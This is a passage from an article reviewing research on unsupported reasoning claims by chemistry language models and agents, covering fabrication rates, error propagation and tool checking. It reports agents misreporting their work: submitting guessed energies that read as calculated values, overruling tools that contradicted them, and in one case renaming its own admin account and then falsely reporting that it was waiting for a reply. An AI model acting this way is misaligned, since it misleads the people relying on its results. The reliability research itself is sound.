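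This is more lenient than the definition used here, because a model's own answer is not evidence for its reasoning and the model never saw the reference molecule. If the model in the aspirin example had instead answered with a molecule that has an amide in place of the acid, the amide claim would match the answer, the other three would still match the reference, and *u* would fall to 0 even though the answer was worse. Only the task of describing a given molecule comes close to the stricter definition.

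The published rates therefore probably understate how many structural claims lack support, although the program might also count some reasonable remarks as fabrications. Models sometimes mention a group because it was present in a precursor, and the program ignores such remarks only when the task is to turn a description into a molecule.

### How often it happens, and whether the answer gives it away

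The team ran four released models (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether-0 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) on twelve tasks and collected 16,107 responses from each model. Even the best model fabricated about one claim in seven, meaning that the claim mentioned a group that was absent from everything that could have supported it.

Li, Ren and colleagues measured how often Chem-R fabricated claims at each stage of its training. The general model it was built from fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%. Further training that rewarded correct answers left the rate at 22.6%, as expected, because a reward for the answer alone is the same whether the reasoning is sound or invented. Only a version that Li, Ren and colleagues retrained with a penalty for fabrication had a much lower rate.

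For Chem-R, they also compared fabrication with correctness on all 3,300 problems that ask for a molecule from a description. The shares in the bottom two rows below follow from their figures by subtraction:

| Chem-R's answer | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Not exactly correct | 37% | 22% | 59% |
| All answers | 65% | 35% | 100% |

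About 31% of the exactly correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim. Traces without a fabrication ended in the right molecule slightly more often than the others (about 43% compared with about 37%), but the correlation between the fabrication score and an exactly correct answer was below 0.02 in absolute value. A chemist who saw only the answer would therefore learn almost nothing about the reasoning.

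One possible reason is that the models made little use of these claims. When Li, Ren and colleagues replaced a correct group name in the reasoning with a wrong one, the answer rarely changed. If so, many of the fabrications would not harm the answer, but they could still cause errors if a person or a later step relied on them as findings.

Good support does not guarantee a right answer either. Li and Bian used the same 3,300 problems to test a different model, which could revise its MolLean steps when the checker rejected them. Every step passed for 1,533 wrong molecules and 1,075 right ones. The checker tests only what the model states, so a model that omits or misstates part of the description can pass every check and build a different molecule.

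Uncertainty might seem a better warning sign than the answer. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when it tries the same question several times. Li, Ren and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt, grouped those that amounted to the same thing, and calculated

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of responses in each group. If all ten agree, *H* is 0. The average for each model lay between about 1.07 and 1.37, while hallucination scores differed several-fold, and the models with more varied answers did not hallucinate more. This comparison rests on the averages of only five models, including the retrained one. It does not rule out that entropy could help pick out the bad traces from a single model.

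The fabrication rates have other limits. An author with chemistry expertise checked 257 of the claims the program extracted and confirmed 249 (96.9%). But nobody counted the claims it missed, so the share of relevant claims it finds is unknown. The program recognises only explicit statements about structure that match its rules, so it would miss most wrong reaction mechanisms, as well as claims such as "the stock is 0.50 M". The four models are also small by current standards, with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They were answering questions on their own, not working as agents with tools.

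### Do better models read molecules better?

Small models are often bad at reading structures, which probably explains some of the fabrications. MolecularIQ has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, and software can compute every answer exactly. Bartmann and colleagues used it to test 38 models that anyone can download. The best, a version of GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5%. ChemDFM-R and ether-0, two of the models that Li, Ren and colleagues found inventing groups, scored 8.7% and 6.5%.

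Bartmann and colleagues also examined 300 traces from questions that no model could answer. The models mostly handled basic SMILES notation and rings, but they made mistakes on functional groups, properties and the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. The top models usually gave an answer of the right type, so formatting was not the main problem. Most of the chemistry-trained models scored lower than the general models they came from.

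On the *MolecularIQ Leaderboard*, GPT-OSS 120B's score rises from 15.9% with low reasoning effort to 26.5% with medium and 47.5% with high. Accuracy also depends on how the molecule is written. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-30B counted atoms correctly 80.5% of the time from standard SMILES and 99.5% of the time from CML, a longer format that lists the atoms and bonds explicitly. Some false claims about structure may therefore be reading errors that a different input format would prevent.

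Stronger models have largely mastered the simpler tasks. According to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, GPT-5 was essentially perfect at counting carbons and rings on another benchmark, and it made one mistake in 108 questions about the shortest path between two points in a molecule. The scores are not directly comparable, because MolecularIQ includes harder questions, some of which ask for five things at once and give credit only if all five are right. Still, GPT-5's results are a reason not to assume that current models invent one functional group in seven.

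Better models still make mistakes on the way to right answers. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models wrote their reasoning in a fixed template of steps, and a program checked each step. One task was to decide whether two SMILES strings stand for the same molecule. On average, the models answered correctly 86.9% of the time, but only 29.9% of their reasoning traces matched the reference on every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 96.7% of the time, and 45% of its traces matched on every step.

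A single mismatch with the reference fails a trace under this test, even though a mismatch is not always an error. When the task was to rank reaction conditions, 99.4% of traces passed the checks that need no reference, such as whether the molecules are valid, but only 11.6% agreed with the reference. Many of the traces that disagreed may have contained reasonable alternatives. That explanation works less well when the task was to compare SMILES strings, because only about 30% of those traces passed even the checks that need no reference. The template may have caused some errors by making models fill in steps they would not otherwise have written.

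The same pattern appears outside chemistry. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 contained a false step. The models wrote these solutions in their own words, as numbered steps, so a rigid template can't explain the errors. But identifying these errors takes more judgement than a search with RDKit. Two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by language models, agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

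## When later steps depend on an earlier claim

An unsupported claim does harm only if something depends on it. If an agent says that its catalyst is a yellow powder and never mentions the colour again, the remark could be wrong without affecting the experiment. The guess about the stock solution mattered because the amount of A in the flask depended on it.

A claim is load-bearing if changing it would change a later step or the result, and inert otherwise. To test a claim, an experimenter changes it, keeps everything else the same, lets the model continue from that point and checks whether the later steps or the result change. Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so a careful test also needs a control, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

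Whether changing an earlier claim affects later steps depends on what else the model can read. If the task sheet also gives the concentration, changing the agent's own note may have no effect, because the model can go back to the sheet. Without the sheet, later steps would depend on the note.

### Changing what the model wrote

Li, Ren and colleagues, who counted invented functional groups, also tested whether answers depended on what the reasoning said about such groups. They took answers that a model had got right, put wrong group names into the reasoning and had the model write the answer again. For comparison, they put the wrong name into the question instead. These are the results for Chem-R:

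| Correct answers tested | What the experimenters changed | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,950, from three tasks | Group names in the reasoning, to synonyms | 2.3% |
| The same | Group names in the reasoning, to wrong ones | 7% |
| The same | The whole reasoning, to that for another molecule | About 30% |
| 669 of these, which had both tests | Group names in the reasoning, to wrong ones | 5.1% |
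| The same 669 | The group name in the question, to a wrong one | 41.3% |

Wrong names in the reasoning flipped only slightly more correct answers than synonyms did, while a wrong name in the question flipped two in five. Across the three models compared, wrong names in the reasoning flipped 1 to 11% of correct answers, depending on the model and task, and wrong names in the question flipped 16 to 78%.

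A second measurement, on the task of turning a description into a molecule, agreed with the first and did not involve rewriting any answers. Li, Ren and colleagues calculated how likely Chem-R was to produce the correct answer before and after each change. A wrong name in the reasoning lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.0007, while a wrong name in the question lowered it by 0.20. For an answer of 20 tokens, the first change would make the correct answer about 1% less likely, and the second would make it about 55 times less likely.

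The reasoning often repeats groups named in the question, so the model might simply have been reading them from there. To check this, Li, Ren and colleagues separated the repeated claims from those the model had worked out itself. Changing either kind had almost no effect.

Replacing all of the reasoning still changed about 30% of the answers, so the reasoning did affect them. Part of this effect comes from the pieces of SMILES that Chem-R often drafts before it answers. Among correct answers with such a draft, replacing the draft with a valid string for a different structure flipped 11.4%, compared with 5.7% for wrong group names. The wrong draft also did more harm than a blank in its place, so it steered the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing useful information. A wrong draft still flipped 11.5% of answers where the original draft contained only part of the structure, so the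 model was not just copying out a finished answer.

Other models may rely on different parts of their reasoning. ChemDFM-R wrote a draft in only 8% of its correct traces. In the retrained version of Chem-R, which invented far fewer groups, wrong group names flipped 1.8% of answers, while wrong drafts flipped 31.9%. The retrained result comes from a single training run, so it may not hold elsewhere.

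### How far this answers the worry

These results count against the argument's second premise, that later steps depend on unsupported claims. Many of the false statements in the traces were about functional groups, and the answers hardly depended on what the traces said about them. Counting each unsupported claim as a potential wrong answer therefore overestimates the danger, probably by a lot.

However, Li, Ren and colleagues changed claims only in traces that had ended in the right answer, so their sample excluded any trace in which an invented group had already led the model to a wrong molecule. The reverse experiment would correct the false claims in traces that ended in wrong answers and count how many answers improved.

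The kind of claim also matters. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, contradicted the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed nearly the same for 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and it still reached its original answer. The paper describes an audit of just 30 traces, too few to produce all three percentages, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

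Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model that has already learned the answer can ignore a false premise, but it has to calculate a result from the numbers it is given. Calculating the volume of a stock solution is much more like answering the mathematics questions than the climate question.

### From a single answer to an agent's run

When Chem-R wrote its answer, the question was still in its context. It could disregard its own wrong remark and read the description of the molecule again. An agent may turn a claim into something that cuts this link:

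- A calculator that receives 0.50 cannot look at the task or the bottle.
- A program that reads a saved file gets the recorded value, perhaps without the reason for it.
- A summary of a long history may keep a conclusion and drop the measurement that would have contradicted it.

Claims that pass through these routes probably affect later results more often than the group names in Chem-R's reasoning affect its answers. They might act more like the wrong names in the question, because the next step receives them as its question. This is an inference from how agents work, and Li, Ren and colleagues did not test it. They warn that a chemist could take a fabricated group as evidence for an answer, but they call this "a plausible risk rather than a measured harm" because they did not study later decisions.

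Sometimes the context contains no better source than the claim itself. In the stock-solution example, the task text does not give the concentration, so a model that reread it carefully would still find nothing to correct the guess.

The examples of such dependence in chemistry are anecdotes and don't show how often it occurs. *ChemOrch* (2025), which describes a system that uses chemical tools to write training examples for language models, mentions tool calls with a malformed SMILES string that led to entirely flawed chains of reasoning. It also reports that models sometimes ignored a tool's result when it conflicted with their prior beliefs, so a later tool call does not always correct an earlier error. In a trace from Ríos-García and colleagues, an agent setting up a simulation mistook a folder for a file and never corrected the mistake, even after further failures.

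*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a case with more steps. An agent had to predict the product of a reaction, check how it had written the product, and then calculate several of its properties. A conventional agent kept its first, unreliable product and retried similar property queries, so the error carried into the later steps. An agent built on a different kind of language model noticed that the product might be wrong. The paper promotes the second design, so this case may have been chosen because it shows the difference clearly.

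Agents that keep gathering evidence can correct early mistakes. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions that require linking up to four facts. In one condition, the model received all the correct passages at once, and in another it searched for passages step by step, revising its working hypothesis as it went. Searching step by step worked better, by up to 25.6 percentage points, partly because models could correct an early hypothesis that had gone wrong. But in some searches, the model followed an irrelevant fact and based later steps on it.

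### Planting an error in an agent's run

The most direct evidence comes from experiments outside chemistry. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, planted errors in the runs of agents that used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Before running an agent's first tool call, the software changed one value to a wrong one that the tool would still accept, such as Manchester instead of London or a different patient's number. Gurram compared each run with one in which the same model did the same task without the planted error.

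Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and the tools rejected none, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and two thirds of the tasks that had gone right went wrong. Most agents in these tasks never repeated the call with the correct value. The overall increase is smaller partly because two of the seven models often failed to execute any tool call, so the wrong value could not spread that way.

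The measured effect also depended on the grading method. Gurram's program, which checked which calls the agent had made and whether the values in the answer came from the right calls, found an overall increase of 22 points. A panel of three language models, which compared each answer with a description of the task, found an increase of only 2.5 points.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to current chemistry agents. The models were old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the prompt did not tell them exactly what inputs each tool required. Many tasks also asked for little more than the value the tool returned, so the answer was bound to depend on the call. However, the test may have been easy on the agents in one respect. They had usually written the correct value in their request, so they could check the result against it. When an agent makes the wrong assumption itself,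 its request and the result agree, so this check would not reveal the error.

Newer models also depend on what their history tells them. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through tasks in simulated everyday apps, just after the agent had changed a database. They then varied two things independently: whether the change was really in the database, and whether the tool's message reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there. The table shows how often they completed the task:

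| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%, so later steps clearly depended on that one line in the history. Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models, and in six the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

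In tasks where the step added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs when the message falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when the message truthfully reported success. A laboratory agent that behaved this way might add a reagent twice.

In another experiment, agents filled in a grid such as a weekly meal plan, and Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then measured how many of the next few entries GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got right. The models got 66% right when given a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. By that point the error was in the grid as well as in the text.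 Similarly, deleting "0.50 M" from a trace after the pump has run does not add the missing material to the flask.

The wrong values in these grids arose during the original runs and were not planted. Agents declared the grid finished in 1,074 of those 1,350 runs, and 393 of those grids contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set, which meant only that the tool had stored it.

False claims from outside sources can also reach an agent's conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave agents that write research reports a set of credible-looking documents arguing for a false conclusion. Some agents adopted it in their final reports, and extra checking before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. By the definition used here, the agents had support for the claim, but their sources were wrong.

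### When one mistake makes the next more likely

In all these experiments, the later steps used one particular claim. A mistake can also raise the risk of further mistakes that do not logically follow from it.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions where they often gave a wrong answer first and then justified it with false statements. In a separate check, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Many of the errors therefore came from building on an answer already given rather than from a lack of knowledge.

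Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long factual answers from small open models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models.

The larger model also made far fewer mistakes to begin with, which qualifies that conclusion. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model therefore made unsupported claims less often in both situations, although its rate rose more after a first mistake.

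Some topics are harder than others, so errors would cluster even if none caused another. Chakrabarti tested for this by using a stronger model to adjust the word choices between an unsupported claim and the next one. This prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors, which is good evidence that the first error partly caused them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolated the effect with a simple task. Models had a list that paired words with numbers, and at each turn they added a new word's number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. They scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, so an old error did not automatically make the new answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

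The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. A chemistry agent usually can't avoid the effect this way, because it needs its earlier results to choose the next experiment.

It is also unclear whether reasoning removes the effect on harder tasks. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when the conversation already contained mistakes. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. Training on examples with artificial errors helped considerably.

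For more realistic agents, there are only rough estimates. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* examines annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks: answering questions with tools, doing simulated household chores and shopping online. In roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of the failed runs, respectively, the agent seemed to get stuck repeating or building on its own mistakes. The paper describes these judgements as subjective, and the figures don't measure how often agents made a mistake and recovered.

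*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In a run the paper describes in detail, an agent with administrator access renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

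## What tools catch and what they let through

A good time to catch a wrong claim before it can spread through a run is when the agent first passes it to a tool. The tool's output comes from outside the model and can contradict what the model has written. How well this works depends on what the tool checks and what the agent does with the result.

### The case for tools

In the optimistic view, tools replace recall with calculation and lookup. An agent with good tools only needs to know which program to call to find a boiling point or count the carbon atoms in a string, and each result bases its reasoning on something outside the model. The next calculation should correct a false belief, and if the model writes a bad tool call, the error message usually shows what to fix.

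There is good evidence for this view. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, built an agent with 29 tools and compared it with the same base model working alone. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with 50 questions per task:

| Task | Alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the molecular formula from a SMILES string | 8% | 100% |
| Work out the chemical name from a SMILES string | 0% | 70% |
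| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% |
| Propose starting materials for a product | 0% | 42% |

Models newer than GPT-4o also benefit from tools. *Crucible* tested 14 models with and without them, and tools at least doubled every model's score.

Software can also stop a faulty calculation before it wastes computing time. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes an agent for calculating the electronic structure of materials, in which a program repairs or blocks invalid input before the main calculation starts. The paper cites another project in which automated error correction cut failures from 25.1% to 1.2% over more than 12,000 calculations.

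Sometimes an agent uses a tool to test its own assumption. In one *Crucible* task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to design a molecule with a "hetero N basic H" and a "hetero N nonbasic", neither of which the task defined. The agent tested some familiar molecules with the program that detects these groups. It learned that the "nonbasic" nitrogen was the kind found in pyridine, the opposite of what a chemist would guess, and then designed a molecule that passed.

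### Three things to check

A tool could check three things about a request:

1. The input is well formed.
2. The computation finishes.
3. The request asks the right question.

Most tools check only the first two. They receive a string or a settings file but not what the result is for, so they cannot check whether the question fits that purpose.

A SMILES string for the wrong molecule can pass a validity check, as COC does when the intended molecule is ethanol. In *Crucible*, MiMo-V2.6-Flash tried to suggest the catalyst DMAP, which is CN(C)c1ccncc1 in SMILES, but wrote CN(C)c1cccnc1. This moves the ring nitrogen by one position and describes a different compound. RDKit returned the string unchanged, which showed only that it represents some molecule. The agent submitted ten sets of reaction conditions, and the last would have been correct with the right string.

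Failed computations can expose larger mistakes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to convert the files for a simulation of insulin from one program's format to another's. The conversion software made the simulation box about 65 nanometres wide, ten times too wide. The program that prepares the simulation accepted the file, but the simulation ran out of memory, which led the agent to find and correct the mistake.

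Smaller mistakes may corrupt a simulation's results without crashing it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 1 femtosecond waste computing time but give valid results, and steps of 10 crash the simulation at once. With steps of 3, the simulation finishes, but its results are corrupted.

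An agent can also run a valid simulation and then calculate the wrong quantity from it. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026) tested eight combinations of base model and scaffold on simulations of battery-type liquids. All eight completed valid simulations, but some explicitly defined a quantity other than the one the task required, computed it with working code, and reported it.

### A calculation that converges on the wrong state

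Quantum chemistry has a standard example of a well-formed but wrong question. To calculate a molecule's energy, the user supplies the atoms' positions, the total charge and the spin multiplicity, which is the number of unpaired electrons plus one. The multiplicity is 1 if all the electrons are paired and 3 if two are unpaired.

Oxygen gas, O₂, has 16 electrons, and in its normal state two of them are unpaired. The correct multiplicity is therefore 3. Suppose an agent enters 1, because most stable molecules have no unpaired electrons:

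- The program checks that the multiplicity is possible. It would reject 2, because 16 electrons cannot leave exactly one unpaired, but it accepts 1.
- The program then adjusts its description of the electrons repeatedly until the energy stops changing. This is called convergence, and it can happen for either multiplicity.
- The program prints an energy. In the units it uses, the total is about −150 for both states, and the true difference between them is about 0.04.

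That small difference is about 22 kcal/mol, while chemists usually want reaction energies to within 1 kcal/mol. Any reaction energy the agent calculates from the wrong state could be useless, even though no program has reported a fault. The output supports a claim about the energy of oxygen with all its electrons paired, but not the claim that this is the energy of ordinary oxygen.

*Crucible* uses wrong spin to illustrate how a successful run can give an invalid result, but it does not count how often agents make this mistake. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a related but harder problem, calculating the energy needed to excite molecules. The agent had to choose which electrons and orbitals to treat in full detail and then work out which state each result described. During such a calculation,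 the program can swap a relevant orbital for an irrelevant one and still converge.

The test covered 84 molecules and 558 known transitions. With the software manual and a database of earlier calculations, the agent produced 139 results that Lee and Rondinelli could match unambiguously to a known transition (24.9%). When they added written expert rules, including one for calculations that converge on the wrong state, the number rose to 246 (44.1%). In most of the failures, the agent identified the wrong state or left its identity ambiguous, rather than making a large numerical error in a state it had identified.

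The rules helped most where they named a specific thing to look for. For excitations in which an electron moves far out from the molecule, matched results rose from 6 to 57 out of 124. For transition-metal compounds, they rose only from 9 to 10 out of 48. The agent ran 576 calculations with the rules and 131 without them, so some of the improvement may come from trying more often.

Written rules also don't help if the agent overlooks them. In a separate test, the agent had full instructions for reproducing published results. Its rules mentioned that two programs weight the states differently, but nothing forced the agent to correct for this. It didn't make the correction for 56 states, and their average error was 0.045 eV, compared with 0.008 eV for the 22 states where it did. Both errors are small, but runs with the wrong weighting finished as normally as the others.

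### Crucible: 1,078 tasks with working software

*Crucible*, published in November 2026, tests how often agents use working software to produce correct chemistry. Its 1,078 tasks come from 18 published datasets and cover molecular design, synthesis planning, laboratory protocols, experiment selection, simulation and interpretation of instrument data. Agents have 75 chemical tools, plus general tools for running Python and handling files. Their code runs offline so they cannot look up the answers. Laboratory tasks use simulated robots or measurements published by other researchers.

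Each model works in a plain ReAct loop, with no second agent to review its work, and may make between 10 and 100 tool calls depending on the task. The verifiers are fixed programs with a separate rule for each type of task, so no language model judges the answers. This table shows some of the tasks, the rule for marking them, the score of the best model overall (GLM-5.3) and the highest score by any model:

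| Task | What earns full credit | GLM-5.3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a reaction or a change of shape | Within 1 kcal/mol of the reference | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Reaction barrier | Within 2 kcal/mol of the reference | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Retrosynthesis | The patent's own route is among ten proposals | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Yield | Within 10 percentage points of the measurement | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Structure from spectra | The first candidate has the right atoms joined in the right way | 0.57 | 0.59 |
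| Choosing experiments | The agent finds the highest yield available | 0.33 | 0.46 |

GLM-5.3 scored 0.545 overall with tools and 0.239 without them. The comparison slightly favours tools, because the 50 tasks on choosing experiments give no credit for untested conditions, and an agent without tools can't test any. But those tasks account for only about 0.015 of GLM-5.3's improvement.

A synthesis route can be good and still score nothing because the patent used another, so a score of 0.545 does not mean that nearly half of the work was chemically wrong. The two DeepSeek models lost more retrosynthesis credit to such mismatches than to unusable routes. In simulation, most models' wrong values were more often within twice the permitted error than beyond it. Still, all 14 models gave wrong energies in some runs where every calculation had finished within the time allowed.

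Anyone can download all 14 models, so the results do not cover the strongest closed models. *MDGYM* (2026), a test of molecular simulation, included some closed models. Runs that finished without an error accounted for 22% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% of those of GPT 5.5, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1% for Qwen 3.8 27B. These are shares of each model's failures, so they do not show that the closed models made more mistakes of this kind. The closed models may have made fewer of the mistakes that stop a program, which would increase the share of failures from runs that finished.

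### Filling in what the tools did not supply

Several of the failures that *Crucible* describes began with a tool that worked properly but did not give the agent everything it needed.

In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule. It planned eight calculations, but the tool refused four because they would have taken too long. The agent recognised that the remaining results were "not enough" for its method, so it estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction it had calculated for the other shape. It submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. The tool's refusals made it clear that results were missing, but nothing checked the agent's assumption that it could scale the correction to replace them.

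MiMo-V2.6-Flash had even less evidence in a similar task. It requested two computationally demanding calculations, but the first ran out of time and the second never started. The agent noted that it had no energies, made a rough estimate from its knowledge of chemical bonds and submitted +7.0 kcal/mol, whereas the reference value was −4.8. The answer was a single number, so anyone who saw only the submission could not tell it from a calculated energy.

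The scoring encouraged such guesses, because a missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero. These two runs therefore don't show what the agents would have done if they could have reported the calculation as incomplete. Seven design tasks are more informative, because no molecule could meet their requirements and the correct answer was to submit nothing. The models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied".

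In other cases the tools returned complete results from an unsuitable set-up. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning calculated the energy barrier of a reaction in which one group replaces another on a carbon atom. It combined a very accurate method with the wrong basis set, the set of mathematical functions a program uses to describe where the electrons are. One of the reactants was a negative ion, whose extra electron spreads far from the atoms, and this basis set had no functions that reached far enough. All six calculations finished, and the agent reported a barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol.

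A negative barrier can be correct, even though it looks like an obvious mistake. The task defined the barrier as the energy of the transition state minus that of the separate reactants, and the attraction between an ion and a molecule can make this negative. For another reaction of the same type, the reference value was −2.7, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice of basis set and submitted −12.7. It identified the basis set as unsuitable only after it had used up the computing time. A rule that rejects negative barriers would have caught both wrong answers, but it would also have rejected the correct value of −2.7.

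The tools gave the models almost nothing to check their yield predictions against. GLM-5.3's prediction of 80% for a reaction that gave 0.5% was not unusual. DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted 88% for a reaction that gave 1%, after seven tool calls that returned formulas and molecular weights but nothing about yield. It had twice considered that the yield might be much lower. Across all the models, only one of 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20% came within 10 percentage points of the actual yield. The best model scored 0.26, the same as always answering 83% would score.

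Expectations of this kind also affected which experiments the agents chose. In the Suzuki tasks, the ligand triphenylphosphine usually gave the highest average yield. The three best models overall started with two more specialised ligands and rarely tested triphenylphosphine, and on these tasks they scored lower on average than most of the weaker models. The tool returned an accurate yield for every experiment, but it could not correct a belief about a ligand that the agent never tried.

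### When the agent overrules a result

Tools sometimes return evidence that a claim is wrong. *Crucible* gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a molecular formula and some spectra and asked it to identify the compound. A tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had a different formula, which ruled it out. The agent still ranked that structure first as the "most plausible real compound" and put a candidate with the correct formula second.

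In another task, the same model wrote a wrong SMILES string for 2,6-dimethylmorpholine. The tool returned the formula C₇H₁₅N, which has no oxygen, although every morpholine contains an oxygen atom. The agent did not flag the mismatch and used the string in its protocol. The tool only converted the string and calculated its properties. A warning would have required comparing the formula with the compound name in the procedure.

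Agents can also give a passed check more weight than it deserves. GLM-5.3-Flash had to work out a structure from several kinds of nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which show how the atoms in a molecule are connected. It noticed that an expected signal was missing but blamed the data. Its only tool call was to a program that compares the numbers of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and the output included the caveat that passing "does not prove the structure". The agent treated the pass as confirmation and submitted a structure with a fluorine atom in the wrong place on a ring. An agent that Ríos-García and colleagues studied similarly dismissed a conflict with measured NMR data as an artefact of the simulation.

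*El Agente Quntur* (2026) presents an agent for quantum chemistry that calculated how different ligands affect the reactions of a platinum compound. Its trend clearly disagreed with the literature, and the agent attributed the disagreement to a difference in method. According to the paper, different methods should still give the same trend, and most of these results were probably wrong. The agent had been told to compare its findings with published work, and it did so, but the comparison did not lead it to correct the result.

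A tool can check an answer correctly and still miss an error that the agent introduces afterwards. In a retrosynthesis task, GLM-5.3 found ten routes and ran each one through the official validator, which accepted them all. The agent then retyped the file instead of submitting it directly, and closed a bracket too early, after the third route. The marking program could not read the answer and gave it zero.

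An agent is sometimes right to distrust a tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict how much energy a molecule releases when it dissolves in water, and two methods gave −5.54 and −0.54 kcal/mol. The agent then estimated the value from a vapour pressure and a solubility that it only partly remembered, and got about −5.6. After investigating further, it chose the first result and came within 0.2 kcal/mol of the measured value. The remembered figures were unsupported, but they helped because the agent used them to choose between two calculations and then tested its choice. A rule that agents must always trust the more elaborate calculation would have produced the wrong answer.

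### When the tool's answer is wrong

Yu and colleagues asked a chemistry expert to classify the mistakes their agent made with GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, such as predicting reactions, wrong tool outputs caused 95.0% of the 102 errors. Of 64 errors on exam questions, 92.2% were mistakes in reasoning and 7.8% came from tools.

The agent nearly always picked the right tool for a specialised task and used it properly, so almost all the remaining errors came from the tools themselves. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that the tools were usually wrong, though many were neural networks that predict reactions or properties, and such predictions are often wrong.

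Tools mostly lowered accuracy on exam questions, which need more reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on one set of questions when it had tools. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their outputs distracts the model from the problem. But tools raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 60.7% to 65.9% on a set with many calculations. When the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt, the Claude agent also outperformed Claude alone on the first set, by 82.9% to 78.6%. These models are at least two generations out of date, so the results are mainly useful for showing the different ways in which tools can fail.

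In one example, the agent had to identify which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity, roughly the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. It used a web search tool, which returned silicon and one value. The correct answer is calcium. The agent concluded that silicon was lowest "based on the electron affinity values obtained", although it had only one value and so could not compare the elements.

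In another example, the agent was trying to predict whether a drug had a particular side effect but left the label "SMILES:" in front of the string, and two tools rejected the input as invalid. Instead of removing the label, the agent turned to a tool called AiExpert, which was another copy of GPT-4o. The agent described the molecule in vague terms, received a general warning about compounds of that sort, and concluded that the drug had the side effect. The reference answer was that it did not. The format check had worked, but the agent replaced the failed calculation with a language model's opinion, and that opinion entered the trace as a tool result.

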